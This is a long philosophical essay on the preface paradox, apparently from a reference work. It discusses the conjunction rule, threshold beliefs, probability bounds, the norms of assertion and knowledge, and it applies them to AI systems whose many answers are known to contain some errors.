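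Some logical requirements still hold. As long as W is greater than R, nobody can coherently believe both a claim and its negation, because the pair always scores R − W, which is less than the zero for believing neither. People must also believe whatever follows from any single belief. Someone who believes that a letter dates from 1889 but not that it dates from the nineteenth century would do better to replace the first belief with the second, which is true in every case where the first is and in some others.

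Coherence in this sense is a weak test, however. The last row of the table also passes it, because no other set can match its score of 4 if letter 3 is the forgery. Yet an archivist who picked letter 3 for no reason would be guessing. The evidence makes each letter equally suspect, and the credences that fit this evidence favour the inconsistent set over the guess. The argument therefore shows that an inconsistent set can be the best one given rational credences, but not which credences are rational.

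The scoring rule is also open to dispute. It rewards a true belief about a page number as much as one about the book's main thesis, although Easwaran relaxes this in an appendix. More seriously, it gives no credit for consistency. Easwaran says that evidence, consistency and justification matter only to the extent that the pursuit of truth explains them. Philosophers who think that a set of beliefs should together describe a way the world could be will reject the rule for this reason, and the arithmetic cannot refute them.

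### Arguments with several premises

The main objection to giving up the conjunction rule is that people seem to need it whenever they argue. Someone who believes that the shop closes at five, and that the walk there takes an hour, concludes that they must leave by four. Neither belief supports the conclusion without the other. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) shows that a set of threshold beliefs contains everything that follows from it if and only if it obeys the conjunction rule. A valid argument from one premise is always safe, because its conclusion is at least as probable as the premise. An argument from several premises is an argument from their conjunction, so giving up the conjunction rule removes this guarantee for every such argument.

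Rejecting the conjunction rule also seems to make people impossible to refute. On the usual understanding, a critic who derives a contradiction from someone's claims has shown that the person must give up at least one of them. But a person who rejects the rule can reply that they believe each claim and never accepted them all together.

Christensen replies that logic governs credences rather than outright beliefs. If an argument is valid, it is rational to be at least as confident in its conclusion as in the claim that all its premises are true. Talbott objects that coherent credences are no easier to achieve than consistent beliefs. A person with perfectly coherent credences would be certain of every logical truth and would know the trillionth digit of pi without looking it up. Nobody is like that, and a psychologist who had studied people's mistakes about probability but claimed to make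 none would sound much like Professor X.

Even so, people can use credences to keep track of an argument without having perfect ones. The rule they need is short. Call the probability that a claim is false its improbability. If an argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' improbabilities. So

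improbability of the conclusion ≤ sum of the improbabilities of the premises

The idea goes back to George Boole in 1854, and Ernest Adams developed it in 1966. It does not assume that the premises are independent. If the walker above is 98 per cent sure of the closing time and 95 per cent sure of the length of the walk, the conclusion is at least 93 per cent probable.

Makinson uses this rule to rescue part of the conjunction rule, which he calls "lossy", like the methods that compress digital photographs. Each use may lose some probability, but only a limited amount, and the result is good enough if the premises start well above the threshold and the reasoner does not combine too many of them. Other everyday patterns of reasoning can lose much more. Birds probably fly, but it does not follow that penguins probably fly, because adding a condition can take a probability from nearly 1 to 0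 in a single step. When two claims are each more probable than not, their conjunction always has a probability above 0.

Makinson contrasts this with a "quick and dirty" policy, under which people treat any claim that passes the threshold as certain until they have reason to reject it. This saves effort but ignores the small risk that each claim is false, and with enough claims the lottery paradox returns. An AI system that stores its earlier answers as facts and builds on them would be following the same policy.

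The sum rule also shows why someone who writes a modest preface is not entitled to believe every claim, even though every claim follows from inconsistent premises in classical logic. If the probabilities of k inconsistent claims sum to at most k − 1, their improbabilities sum to at least 1. The rule then guarantees only that a conclusion drawn from them has a probability of at least zero, which gives it no support.

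Deriving a contradiction from someone's beliefs can still refute them too, as long as it takes reasonably few claims. If a critic derives a contradiction from four claims, the probabilities of those claims sum to at most three, so at least one of them is no higher than 0.75. Anyone whose threshold for belief is 0.9 has to give up at least one of the four. If the contradiction takes a thousand claims, at least one must have a probability of 0.999 or less, but someone with the same threshold can still believe all of them. This seems to match practice. A contradiction between two pages of a book is embarrassing, but a reader who pointed out that the whole book contradicts its preface would not expect the author to withdraw anything.

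A further question is how far someone who believes the preface statement can go in combining their other beliefs. Hawthorne and Bovens used variants of the preface and lottery paradoxes to work out a precise relationship between outright belief and degrees of confidence. For example, a person's beliefs about lotteries can reveal their threshold, the degree of confidence they need to believe something. If they believe that a given ticket will lose in a fair lottery of 100 tickets, but not in one of 50, their threshold must lie between 0.98 and 0.99.

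A similar limit applies to combining beliefs about a book. Suppose a book has ten chapters of a hundred sentences each. An author who believes of every chapter that it is free of error, and also believes the preface statement, has eleven beliefs that cannot all be true. The author's credences in these eleven claims can all reach 10/11, or about 0.91, but they cannot all reach 0.95. With a threshold of 0.95, an author who believes the preface statement may also believe every sentence, and perhaps every page, but not every chapter. The conjunction rule therefore holds only over short stretches of text, and the preface statement helps determine how short they must be.

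### A report with forty claims

Suppose an AI system writes a report on whether a restaurant meets the forty conditions for a licence. The report makes one claim about each condition, and each claim is 99 per cent likely to be true. The conclusion that the restaurant needs no new fire inspection follows from three of the claims, while the conclusion that it meets every condition depends on all forty. The table shows how the probability of a conclusion falls as the number of claims it depends on rises.

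| Claims needed | Guaranteed by the sum rule | Probability that all are true, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 97.0% |
| 5 | 95% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 90% | 90.4% |
| 20 | 80% | 81.8% |
| 40 | 60% | 66.9% |

The owner can rely on the conclusion about the fire inspection almost as safely as on a single claim. The conclusion about the licence is guaranteed only a probability of at least 60 per cent, although the report supports each of its premises just as well. Its probability could be as high as 99 per cent if the claims were all true or all false together, but the owner would need to know that they were before relying on the higher figure.

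If the claims are independent, the preface statement for this report has a probability of about 33 per cent. At a threshold of 0.9, the owner should believe each of the forty claims, but should believe neither that all of them are true nor that at least one is false. These beliefs are consistent, yet the conjunction rule already fails. It fails for sets much too small to make the preface statement believable, so the rule can mislead a person who never faces the paradox.

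The sum rule assumes that the argument from the premises is valid, but an AI system can get that wrong too. Talbott makes this point about mathematicians. When Andrew Wiles first presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a colleague found an error in it, and when Wiles produced a new proof a year later, it would have been irrational to be as confident of the theorem as of the premises. Adding the risk of a faulty inference to the sum corrects for this. If that risk is 1 per cent, the guarantee for the conclusion about the fire inspection drops from 97 to 96 per cent.

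The premises need not be equally probable. If two of the three claims are 99.9 per cent likely to be true and the third is 80 per cent likely, the guarantee is 79.8 per cent. Nearly all of the loss comes from the third claim, so checking that claim helps most. When a conclusion needs all forty claims, checking one hardly helps. To give the conclusion about the licence the same 97 per cent guarantee, the system would have to cut each claim's chance of error from one in a hundred to less than one in 1,300.

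## Can the inconsistency be avoided instead?

Many philosophers would rather keep the conjunction rule, partly because they doubt that anyone can do without it. Smith imagines someone filling in a truth table with a column for each of several claims and a last column for "all of them are true". Someone who writes T for every claim but hesitates over the last column seems not to understand "and". If believing each sentence of a book amounts to believing the whole book, the author has to give up some other belief.

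Dropping the rule may not be enough. *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox* (Lissia and Sprenger, 2024) derives the paradox from modus ponens, the inference from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". In the logician's sense of "if", the preface statement for the bridge leaflet is equivalent to "if A, then if B, then not C". The writer believes this and believes A, so should believe "if B, then not C". The writer also believes B, so should believe that C is false, but the writer believes C. These two beliefs contradict each other directly, although the writer never joined any claims with "and".

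Defenders of consistency need not condemn every inconsistency. Sharon Ryan's dissertation, *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991), argues that a person can rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements only if they don't know it is inconsistent. Gottlob Frege, for example, believed the axioms of his logical system for years before Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction. Frege was not irrational to believe them then, but he would have been if he had read Russell's letter and changed nothing. By this standard, Makinson's author is irrational, because the conflict between the book and its preface is obvious. A developer who stores a million answers and never compares them is not, although it seems odd that failing to check should make the developer more rational.

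### Giving up the preface statement

Ryan argues that the author should not believe the preface statement. The author's record justifies believing that the book very probably contains errors, but not believing outright that it contains one, since every sentence might still be true. Mark Kaplan takes the same view. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (Doerpmund, 2013) describes a motive Keith Lehrer gave for it. A person who hopes to accept every truth and reject every falsehood has some chance of succeeding, however slim, but has none after accepting that one of their own beliefs is false. Lehrer allowed that other policies might be equally rational.

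The drawback is that the author may then believe that the book contains no errors. Christensen aimed the story of Professor X and the prize at philosophers who accept this, including Kaplan, who replied in *Coming to terms with our human fallibility* (2013). One possible defence is that decisions about money should depend on credence. X's credence that he will win the prize is low, so he should buy the used car after all. This protects X from a bad decision but leaves him with a belief that he would be foolish to act on. The problem extends beyond authors. Talbott points out that a person would be insufferable if they insisted, every time their memory conflicted with someone else's, that the other person was mistaken.

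Jacquette (2008), in *Logic of the Preface Paradox*, suggests attaching each claim to its own evidence. An author can then say that a book is probably free of error given the care that went into it, and that it probably contains errors given the record of other books. These statements do not conflict, but the author has both kinds of evidence and needs a single view of the book. Jacquette concedes that the paradox returns when the author considers all the evidence together.

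An audit that finds actual errors in an AI system's answers does not refute Ryan's position. A developer who finds 90 false answers in a sample of 1,000 stops believing those 90, and it is still only probable that the remaining answers contain an error.

The inconsistency is harder to avoid if the developer learns that there are errors but not where they are. Organisers of AI tests sometimes keep the correct answers secret to prevent cheating. Suppose a developer submits 10,000 answers to such a test and gets back only a score of 91 per cent. Ryan considered a similar case, in which an author receives a fallible report that their book contains a falsehood, and concluded that an author with good reason for every claim should dismiss the report. That might be sensible if the test had found one supposed error, since the organisers' own answers may be wrong. But even if 3 per cent of the questions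 were faulty, as OpenAI estimated for SimpleQA, they would account for at most 300 of the 900 supposed errors.

The developer therefore has to accept that some of the answers are false. In 1996 Ryan proposed that if someone has good reason to believe each statement in a competing set, but also good reason to believe that at least one is false, they are not justified in believing any of them. Smith reads Ryan's definition of "competing" as covering any set known to contain a falsehood. On this reading, the developer would have to give up all 10,000 answers, including about 9,100 true ones.

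### Believing that most of the claims are true

Hannes Leitgeb's solution keeps the modest preface and weakens the author's commitment to the rest of the book. He holds that someone who publishes a great many sentences asserts only that the vast majority of them are true, perhaps at least 980 in a book of a thousand. Lissia and Sprenger describe this belief as a long list of alternatives of the form "either this selection of sentences is true, or that one, and so on". If the sentences are independent and each has a credence of 0.99, the author should expect ten errors, and the chance of more than twenty is below 0.2 per cent. The author can therefore be confident in the book and expect errors in it without contradiction.

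But the author no longer believes any particular sentence, which Lissia and Sprenger find unsatisfactory. Leitgeb makes an exception for everyday conversation, where a person who makes a single claim does assert it. It is unclear whether this exception covers an AI system's answer, because the user sees a reply to one question and the developer sees one sentence among millions.

If the answer is one sentence among millions, the user learns little from it. Someone who asks when a museum opened learns that the vast majority of the system's answers are true, and nearly all of those are about something else. The user can still use the system's error rate to judge how confident to be in the date, but the system has not asserted the date. If the date is wrong, the developer can reply that the vast majority of answers are still true. The restaurant owner is worse off, because two of the three claims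 about the fire inspection could be false even if at least 38 of the report's forty claims are true.

If the answer is instead an ordinary assertion, the user gets what they asked for. But a developer who endorses every such answer is committed to all of them, and the preface problem returns.

Leitgeb's wider theory of belief allows a person to believe a claim in one context but not in another. A developer might believe the museum's opening date when considering that question alone, but not as one of a million answers considered together. Lissia and Sprenger object that rational belief then depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. It could be rational for the developer to believe the date while replying to a user's complaint, but not an hour later when reading the same date in a spreadsheet, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

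Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, also appeals to context but lets the author believe each sentence. In Clarke's example, a historian named Jennifer has just finished a series of lectures when a Professor Socrates tells her that claiming so many things amounts to claiming she made no errors, which is arrogant. Jennifer replies that she did not address whether all her claims are right, and that if she had, she would have said that she had surely made some errors. Clarke finds this reasonable and concludes that her beliefs are consistent, because the possibilities she means to rule out in the preface differ from those she rules out in the lectures. Her reply is reasonable, but someone who rejects the conjunction rule could say much the same, so it doesn't show that her beliefs are consistent.

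Simon Evnine had proposed another way to avoid the inconsistency. He argued that the preface is about the author's beliefs, and authors rarely have an accurate list of their beliefs. Clarke answers that the contradiction returns for any author who does have such a list. An AI developer with complete logs has one.

### Pollock's rules of defeat

Pollock's later paper, also called *The Paradox of the Preface* (1986), begins with an author whose friend is a probability theorist. The friend observes that such a long book almost certainly contains a falsehood. Since no claim seems worse than the others, the friend concludes that the author is not entitled to believe any of them.

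Pollock accepts this reasoning for lottery tickets and calls it collective defeat. A defeater is evidence that removes or weakens a belief's justification. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. In a lottery, the reasons for believing that each ticket will lose are equally good, but their conclusions cannot all be true, so the reasons defeat one another. Pollock argues that books are different.

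1. Books of this kind nearly always contain an error, which is a reason to believe the preface statement.
2. If all the sentences but one are true, the book contains an error only if the remaining sentence is false, which is unlikely.
3. The author's reasons for the sentences therefore provide an undercutting defeater for the preface statement.
4. The preface statement provides only a rebutting defeater for the sentences, and undercutting defeaters take priority.
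5. The author may therefore believe that every sentence in the book is true.

The argument fails for a lottery at step 2, because if every other ticket has lost, the last one must have won. Pollock compares the friend's mistake to the gambler's fallacy. The chance of at least one tail in six tosses of a fair coin is 63/64, but after five heads it is only 1/2. A gambler who is still 63/64 confident of a tail has ignored the five heads.

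Pollock illustrates the priority in step 4 with a badly designed warning light. The light turns from green to white when a room fills with poison gas, but the gas is green and makes the white light look green through the window. A camera close to the light shows that it is white. Anyone who knows how the system works should trust the camera, because a white light means the room is full of green gas, which explains why the light looks green through the window.

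The comparison with the gambler has a weakness, because the gambler has seen five heads but the author has not seen 999 sentences turn out to be true. If each sentence independently has a 0.99 probability of being true, the chance that all 999 are true is about one in 23,000, so step 3 relies on an assumption that is almost certainly false.

Doerpmund raised a related objection in work on default reasoning, in which a computer program draws plausible conclusions from incomplete information and withdraws them if it learns more. Pollock had developed such a program, OSCAR. Doerpmund notes that a program that has drawn more than 1,000 conclusions, each 99.9 per cent probable, has good reason to think that at least one is wrong. If collective defeat applied to all of them, default reasoning would be impossible, so Pollock needs the distinction between books and lotteries.

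According to Doerpmund, the distinction would leave hardly any uncertain claim safe from being undercut. In a lottery with a million tickets where one draw in a hundred has no winner, the probability that some ticket wins is 99 per cent. If all the tickets but one have lost, either the last ticket has won or the draw has no winner, and the second is about 10,000 times as likely. The losing tickets therefore undercut the belief that there is a winner, just as the sentences undercut the preface. On Pollock's rules, we should believe that every ticket has lost, although there is a 99 per cent chance that one has won. The same problem arises for almost any uncertain claim, because we can divide it into many unlikely possibilities.

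Pollock could reply that "all the other tickets have lost" is too improbable to use as evidence. But "all the other sentences are true" is also improbable, and if it can't be used as evidence either, the sentences of a book are again subject to collective defeat.

The test with secret answers raises a further difficulty for Pollock's defeater, which applies to a statistical inference. A developer who knows that 600 of 10,000 answers are false has not relied on such an inference. If the answers are all equally well supported, collective defeat applies to them as it does to lottery tickets.

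### Conflicting obligations

Lissia and Sprenger look for a middle way by comparing beliefs with obligations. Their example is Laura, a historian in treatment for perfectionism. Her therapist, who has an excellent record, advises her to leave one deliberate mistake in her new book. Laura has good reason to follow the advice, so she ought to include an error somewhere. But every claim in the book is important, so she ought to report each one correctly. She cannot meet all these obligations, and there is no particular claim that she ought to get wrong.

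Logicians who study obligations have long worked on such conflicts. Lou Goble proposed combining two obligations only if it is permissible to fulfil both. Lissia and Sprenger apply the same restriction to belief. Someone who believes A and believes B should also believe "A and B", unless they reject it, meaning they believe it is false. The author can keep combining sentences until they reach a claim they reject, such as the claim that the whole book is true. The rule does not mention probability, but Lissia and Sprenger show that it is compatible with half of the threshold view, namely that a high credence is enough for belief, though not necessary for it. If the threshold is 0.95, the author must reject any combination with a probability below 0.05.

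Combinations just above that limit cause trouble. If each sentence is independent and has a credence of 0.99, the author may believe that 298 of them are all true, at a probability of about 5 per cent, but must reject the same claim about 299. The author also can't suspend judgement about a combination of believed sentences. The restaurant owner, who believes each of the forty claims in the report, would have to either believe that all forty are true or believe that at least one is false. Suspending judgement seems much more sensible, since the probability that all forty are true is about 67 per cent.

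Lissia and Sprenger add that an author who expects at most one error will believe every combination that leaves out just one sentence. This is hard to reconcile with the 5 per cent limit. If exactly one of a hundred equally doubtful sentences is false, any given 99 are all true only if the one left out is the false one, which has a probability of 1 per cent.

The restricted rule prevents the author from believing an outright contradiction, but the sentences and the preface statement still cannot all be true. An inconsistent set can also contain as few as three beliefs, which makes the inconsistency hard to excuse by pointing to the size of the set. Lissia and Sprenger accept that, in a lottery with 1,000 tickets, a person may believe anything more probable than not. If we divide the tickets into three nearly equal groups, the person may believe that the winner is not in the first group, not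 in the second and not in the third, although one of these beliefs must be false.

### Smith's appeal to explanation

Smith's own solution replaces high probability with a different requirement for justified belief. Evidence justifies a belief only if, given that evidence, the belief's falsehood would need a special explanation. If a wall looks red but isn't, something must explain the mismatch, such as a hidden red light, so looking at the wall justifies believing that it is red. If a ticket with a one-in-a-hundred chance wins the lottery, nothing needs explaining, because some ticket had to win. The odds therefore don't justify believing that a ticket has lost.

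An author's track record does not justify the preface statement either. An error-free book might surprise and delight the author, but it would need no further explanation, since the author checked every claim and the checks could simply have worked each time. The conjunction rule also holds on this theory. If, given the evidence, each sentence's being false would need explaining, then so would any error in the book. The author may therefore believe that the book has no errors, which Smith acknowledges is a serious drawback. The justification for believing the whole book is exactly as strong as the justification for its weakest sentence, however many sentences there are.

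Francesco Praolini devised a harder case, in which a publisher's omniscient referee tells the author that the book contains one false claim, without saying which. Smith answers that the author loses justification only for the claims that were least justified to begin with. The guest at the drinks reception had read one fact about primates in an encyclopedia and another in a newspaper, and had overheard the third in conversation. After the primatologist's remark, the guest may keep believing the first two and give up the third. Praolini objects that learning of only one error in a long book should raise the author's confidence in every claim. Smith replies that this assumes the author should have expected several errors, which a defender of the conjunction rule denies.

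If the claims are all equally well supported, the author has to give up every one. Smith accepts this. In his example, a shopper who learns that one box in a row of cereal boxes is empty should no longer believe of any given box that it contains cereal. He also mentions the Australian strawberry scare of 2018, when supermarkets withdrew strawberries after people found needles in a few of the millions sold each week. But the recall may show only how bad it would be to swallow a needle, not that nobody could reasonably believe a given strawberry was safe.

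In *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, Littlejohn and Dutant (2020) argue that the theory gives the wrong result in preface cases. In one of their examples, a woman easily reads every letter in an eye test, and the optometrist then tells her that she made one mistake. If all the letters looked equally clear, Smith's principle requires her to give up all her answers, which seems excessive.

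Praolini concludes that either the conjunction rule fails or only true beliefs can be justified. If only true beliefs can be justified, the author never had justification for the false claim, so the paradox cannot arise. But this is little help to an author who can't tell which claim is false. A similar difficulty affects knowledge. Hong argues in *Prefaces, Knowledge, and Questions* that the most plausible way to keep the conjunction rule for knowledge is to accept that, in any given context, we do not know much.

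### Ten errors in a sample of 10,000

Suppose a system has given a million answers. The developer checks a random 10,000 of them, finds ten that are false and withdraws those ten. The measured error rate is 0.1 per cent, and the other 990,000 answers probably contain between about 470 and 1,820 errors, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If they contained none, the only ten false answers in the million would all have landed in a 1 per cent sample, and the chance of that is about one in 100 billion billion. The calculation assumes only that the developer chose the sample at random, not that errors are independent.

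Ryan, Kaplan, Pollock and Smith can accept these figures. But if the developer is justified in believing each of the 990,000 answers outside the sample, then under their solutions the developer may also believe that none of them is false, and therefore that the sample caught every error by luck. This is much harder to accept than the belief that one carefully checked book is free of error.

Smith's theory may avoid this result if the audit reveals a cause of the errors. Suppose all ten errors arose because the system misreads dates in scanned documents, and thousands of the unchecked answers rely on similar documents. If none of those answers were wrong, that would need an explanation. The developer could therefore believe that some are wrong, and would have to stop believing the least well-supported ones.

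Ryan and Smith can also reply more simply that the developer isn't justified in believing any individual answer. The developer has not read the 990,000 answers and knows only that about 99.9 per cent of the system's answers are true. This is the same kind of evidence as the odds in a lottery, which they think cannot justify believing that a given ticket has lost. The developer should believe only that each answer is very probably true and that there are very probably some false ones. These beliefs are consistent, but the developer no longer believes any of the answers outright. A user who has read the page that an answer cites may be justified in believing it, because a wrong opening date on a museum's website would need explaining, whereas a system's wrong guess would not.

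The restricted conjunction rule allows the developer to believe the preface statement, but it also allows some strange beliefs. With a credence of 0.999 in each answer, a threshold of 0.95 and independent errors, the developer may believe that a batch of 2,994 answers contains no errors. The developer could divide the 990,000 answers into 331 batches and believe this of every batch, while expecting about three errors in each.

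Leitgeb's proposal fits the audit's measurement best. The audit supports the claim that at least 99.8 per cent of the remaining answers are true, which is consistent with the preface statement, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise. But that claim doesn't entitle the developer to believe the answer to any particular question.

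## May a speaker assert each answer and also assert that some are false?

A developer can suspend judgement about a million answers, but the system has already given them to people. The norm of assertion determines whether the system may give each answer and whether anyone may add the preface statement that some are false. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, sets out four candidates for this norm: a speaker may assert a claim only if it is true, only if they know it, only if they have justification for believing it, or only if they believe it.

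### Truth, knowledge and reasonable belief

If speakers may assert only what is true, Makinson's author must break that norm somewhere. If the book contains errors, the author breaks the norm by asserting the false sentences, but the preface statement is true. If the book contains no errors, the author breaks the norm only by asserting in the preface that it does.

In a long book, the preface statement is the sentence least likely to be false. An author who writes a thousand independent sentences, each with a credence of 0.99, should expect ten false ones, and the preface statement adds only 0.00004 to that total. Deleting it would therefore leave nearly all the expected falsehoods in place. In the leaflet about the bridge, by contrast, the three claims account for 0.96 expected falsehoods and the preface statement adds another 0.31.

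Nobody can know a falsehood, so every assertion that breaches the truth norm also breaches the knowledge norm. Some true answers may breach the knowledge norm too, because a lucky guess can be true without being known. The preface statement can satisfy the knowledge norm, since a developer whose audit has found ten false answers knows that some of the system's answers were false.

Under a norm of reasonable belief, the author can make all n+1 assertions without breaking the norm, because it applies to one assertion at a time and the author has good reasons for each. This assumes that inconsistent beliefs can be rational. Ryan and Smith would say that the author has no justification for believing the preface statement outright, and so breaks the norm by asserting it. A norm that required only belief would be even easier to satisfy, but it would let careless authors publish whatever they believed.

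Several experiments have tested which norm people apply. Graham reviews a series about Maria, who owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory. A guest asks whether she has a certain Rolex, and the inventory wrongly lists one. In John Turri's original version, more than 80 per cent of participants said that Maria should not tell the guest she has the watch, compared with 3 per cent when the inventory was right. Turri concluded that assertion requires truth and also knowledge.

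But "should" can refer to what the rules allow or to what would achieve the speaker's aim, and Maria's aim is to tell the truth. Marsili and Wiegmann had Maria give her answer and then asked participants whether she should have said it. This time 77.5 per cent of the responses allowed a false but well-supported assertion. Reuter and Brössel got almost the same figure when they asked whether she was permitted to say it. Defenders of the truth norm reply that participants were excusing Maria for breaking a rule. When Marsili and Wiegmann let the participants who had sided with her say that she had broken a rule but was excusable, 90 per cent said instead that she had broken no rule. In a differently worded test, though, about a quarter treated her as merely excusable. Graham favours the view that an assertion needs only justification to be permissible but must express knowledge to be good.

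Maria's inventory resembles an AI system with a low error rate. Turri's version told participants that Maria knew the inventory was extremely accurate but not perfect. Marsili and Wiegmann, following Reuter and Brössel, left that sentence out. Their results therefore concern a speaker who makes an unlucky mistake, and people might be harsher on a speaker who expected some mistakes.

### Should a speaker who is certain to break the norm stop speaking?

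Under the truth and knowledge norms, a speaker who makes enough assertions can predict that some of them will break the norm, which suggests an argument for staying silent.

1. A speaker must not break the norm of assertion.
2. A speaker who gives all these answers is certain to break it somewhere.
3. So the speaker must not give all these answers.

The conclusion counts against the whole set but not against any particular answer, so the speaker doesn't know which ones to withhold. Withholding a few would hardly help. If the answers are independent, the system with 900,000 answers, each at a credence of 0.999, could give only 692 of them and still have an even chance of making no error. It would withhold about 898,000 true answers to avoid about 900 false ones.

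The argument also proves too much, because it would turn a rule against individual acts into a rule against every activity in which someone will eventually break it. Someone who drives to work for forty years will almost certainly exceed the speed limit at some point without noticing. The law forbids each instance of speeding, but nobody infers that it forbids commuting.

A speaker who stays silent can't violate a norm of assertion, because such a norm restricts what people say and never requires them to speak. But anyone who thinks true answers are worth having must weigh them against the false ones, as Easwaran's scoring rule does. If one false answer could be catastrophic, the certainty of an error may be a good reason to stop answering, though because of the potential harm rather than the breach itself.

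Defenders of the truth and knowledge norms can add that most of these breaches are blameless. Graham describes another of Turri's cases, in which Doreen speeds because a mechanic's mistake has made her speedometer read too low. She breaks the law but has an excuse. A developer who knows the system's error rate is more like a driver who knows that her speedometer is wrong on one trip in a thousand. For any particular false answer, the developer can still say that nothing marked it as false, but can't claim to be surprised that some answers were false. The developer therefore has more reason than Doreen to keep checking for errors and to correct those that are found.

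### Why the preface statement does not make the author a liar

A liar asserts something that they believe to be false. Makinson's author believes that something they assert is false. The two descriptions sound alike, but they differ in what the belief is about. Let A(p) mean that the speaker asserts p, let B(p) mean that the speaker believes p, and read ∃p as "there is a claim p such that". The author's position is

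B(∃p (A(p) ∧ ¬p))

and the liar's is

∃p (A(p) ∧ B(¬p))

The author believes that the set contains a false claim, whereas the liar believes that one particular claim is false. The leaflet about the bridge shows that the author's formula can be true when the liar's is false. The writer's credence that at least one of the three claims is false is 0.69, just high enough for belief, but the credence that any given claim is false is only 0.32. With more claims, the gap can become much larger.

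The preface statement is also an assertion, so the author would be lying if they believed it was false, which would mean believing that every sentence in the book is true. An author who follows the conjunction rule does believe this, and so asserts in the preface something they also believe to be false. An author who rejects the rule avoids the lie because they don't believe that every sentence is true, even though they believe each one.

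Benton remarks in *Lotteries and Prefaces* that an author who stands by each claim in a book seems also to affirm their conjunction. If so, the book and its preface together assert a contradiction. But this relies on the conjunction rule, which is no more obvious for assertion than for belief. A witness who has answered a hundred questions honestly can still reply "probably not" when a lawyer asks whether every answer was correct.

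The liar's formula becomes true once someone identifies a false statement and keeps asserting it. If the developer in the audit let the system keep giving the ten answers known to be false, the general admission that some answers are false would be no defence. It is a separate question whether a court would treat knowing that some answers are false the same way as knowing which ones are.

### Knowing each answer and knowing them all

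The knowledge norm raises the question of whether a speaker can know each of many true answers without knowing that all of them are true. In *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio imagine that Suzy knows many things about the future, each of which has a small chance of turning out false. She combines them one at a time and, if the conjunction rule holds for knowledge, ends up knowing a long conjunction that is almost certain to be false. But a belief so unlikely to be true hardly seems like knowledge.

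One reply is to limit how much a person can know at once, but there seems to be no principled way to choose which of Suzy's beliefs should count as knowledge. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio also give a version that doesn't combine beliefs. In it, many people each drop a marble, and each believes that their own marble will land on the floor. According to quantum mechanics, every marble has a tiny chance of passing through the floor.

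1. Someone knows a claim only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. Philosophers call this condition safety.
2. With enough marbles, there is a high chance that at least one will pass through the floor.
3. Whatever has a high chance of happening could easily happen.
4. So at least one person could easily have been wrong, and does not know where their marble will land.
5. Everyone is in the same position, so nobody knows.

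This conclusion is hard to accept, because what one person knows about a marble should not depend on how many other people are dropping marbles. An AI system's users are in a similar position, since each receives a separate answer. It would be strange if a user could learn a museum's opening date from a system with ten users but not from an equally accurate system with ten million. The chance of a marble passing through a floor is so small that no actual number of drops would make it likely to happen, but AI systems make errors far more often.

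Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider three responses. The first is to allow knowledge even when the person would have been wrong in a few close possibilities. The conjunction rule then fails for knowledge, because the exceptions for different claims add up. The second is to decide separately for each belief what could easily have happened. They consider this a serious option, though it probably means giving up the conjunction rule too. The third is to deny step 3.

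In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) keeps the conjunction rule by separating safety from probability. On his account, knowledge depends on safety, and a claim is safe if it is true in every possibility close to the actual one. If each of a thousand claims is true in all of those possibilities, so is their conjunction. Someone can therefore know a long conjunction even though its objective probability was low. In his *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio*, he observes that the underlying problem faces all but the most extreme theories of knowledge.

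A drawback of this reply is that it allows something to be very likely and yet not a close possibility. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio point out that a washing machine with a high chance of breaking down could surely break down easily. Another difficulty concerns how a person arrives at the conjunction. On Williamson's theory, someone who deduces a conclusion uses a method that includes their methods for believing each premise. Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *Safety, Closure, and Extended Methods* that this would make it implausibly easy for people to find out what their own methods are.

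Williamson's reply can apply only when all the claims are true, but the preface statement is believable because some probably aren't. Hong discusses an author, Xin, who learns from God that exactly one claim in her book is false. If Xin knew every true claim, and the conjunction rule held for knowledge, she could deduce which claim was false. On the same assumptions, the developer who submits 10,000 answers to a test and gets back only a score of 9,100 could deduce which 900 answers were wrong.

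Defenders of the rule might say that Xin loses some of her knowledge when God speaks, but this would be odd, because the news should make her more confident of each claim, as in Praolini's case of the omniscient referee. Hong keeps the rule by making knowledge relative to a question. Xin can know when the Battle of Hastings took place if that is the question, but there is no single question relative to which she knows everything true in her book. This suits a system that answers one question at a time, because each true answer could meet the knowledge norm when the system gives it.

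Giving up the conjunction rule for knowledge is simpler but may not remove the problem. *Single Premise Deduction and Risk* (Lasonen-Aarnio 2008) argues that deductions from a single premise also carry risk, so the strongest argument against combining premises also counts against single-premise deductions. Someone with a tiny chance of error at each step will probably make an error somewhere in a long enough chain, even if every step has only one premise.

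### Moore's paradox

"It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining" could easily be true, since people are often unaware of the weather, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed such sentences in 1942, and the puzzle is known as Moore's paradox. On the usual explanation, the speaker presents themselves as believing that it is raining by asserting it, and then denies believing it.

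A speaker who has made many claims can say "It is raining, and some of what I say is false" without the clash in Moore's sentence, because the speaker can believe that it is raining and think that the false claim is somewhere else. The remark becomes stranger, and more like Moore's sentence, as the number of other claims shrinks. "The bridge opened in 1889, and one of my thousand claims about it is false" sounds modest. If the speaker had made only three claims, a listener would wonder why the speaker still vouches for the date. If the speaker had made only one, the sentence would be a contradiction.

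Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, ran the first test of Moore's paradox in language models. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 models with downloadable weights from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, each with and without reasoning before it answered. The researchers wrote 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each three endings: "but I don't believe that", the harmless "but that's okay", and the contradictory "but it isn't". They told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely said the sentence and asked whether it made sense.

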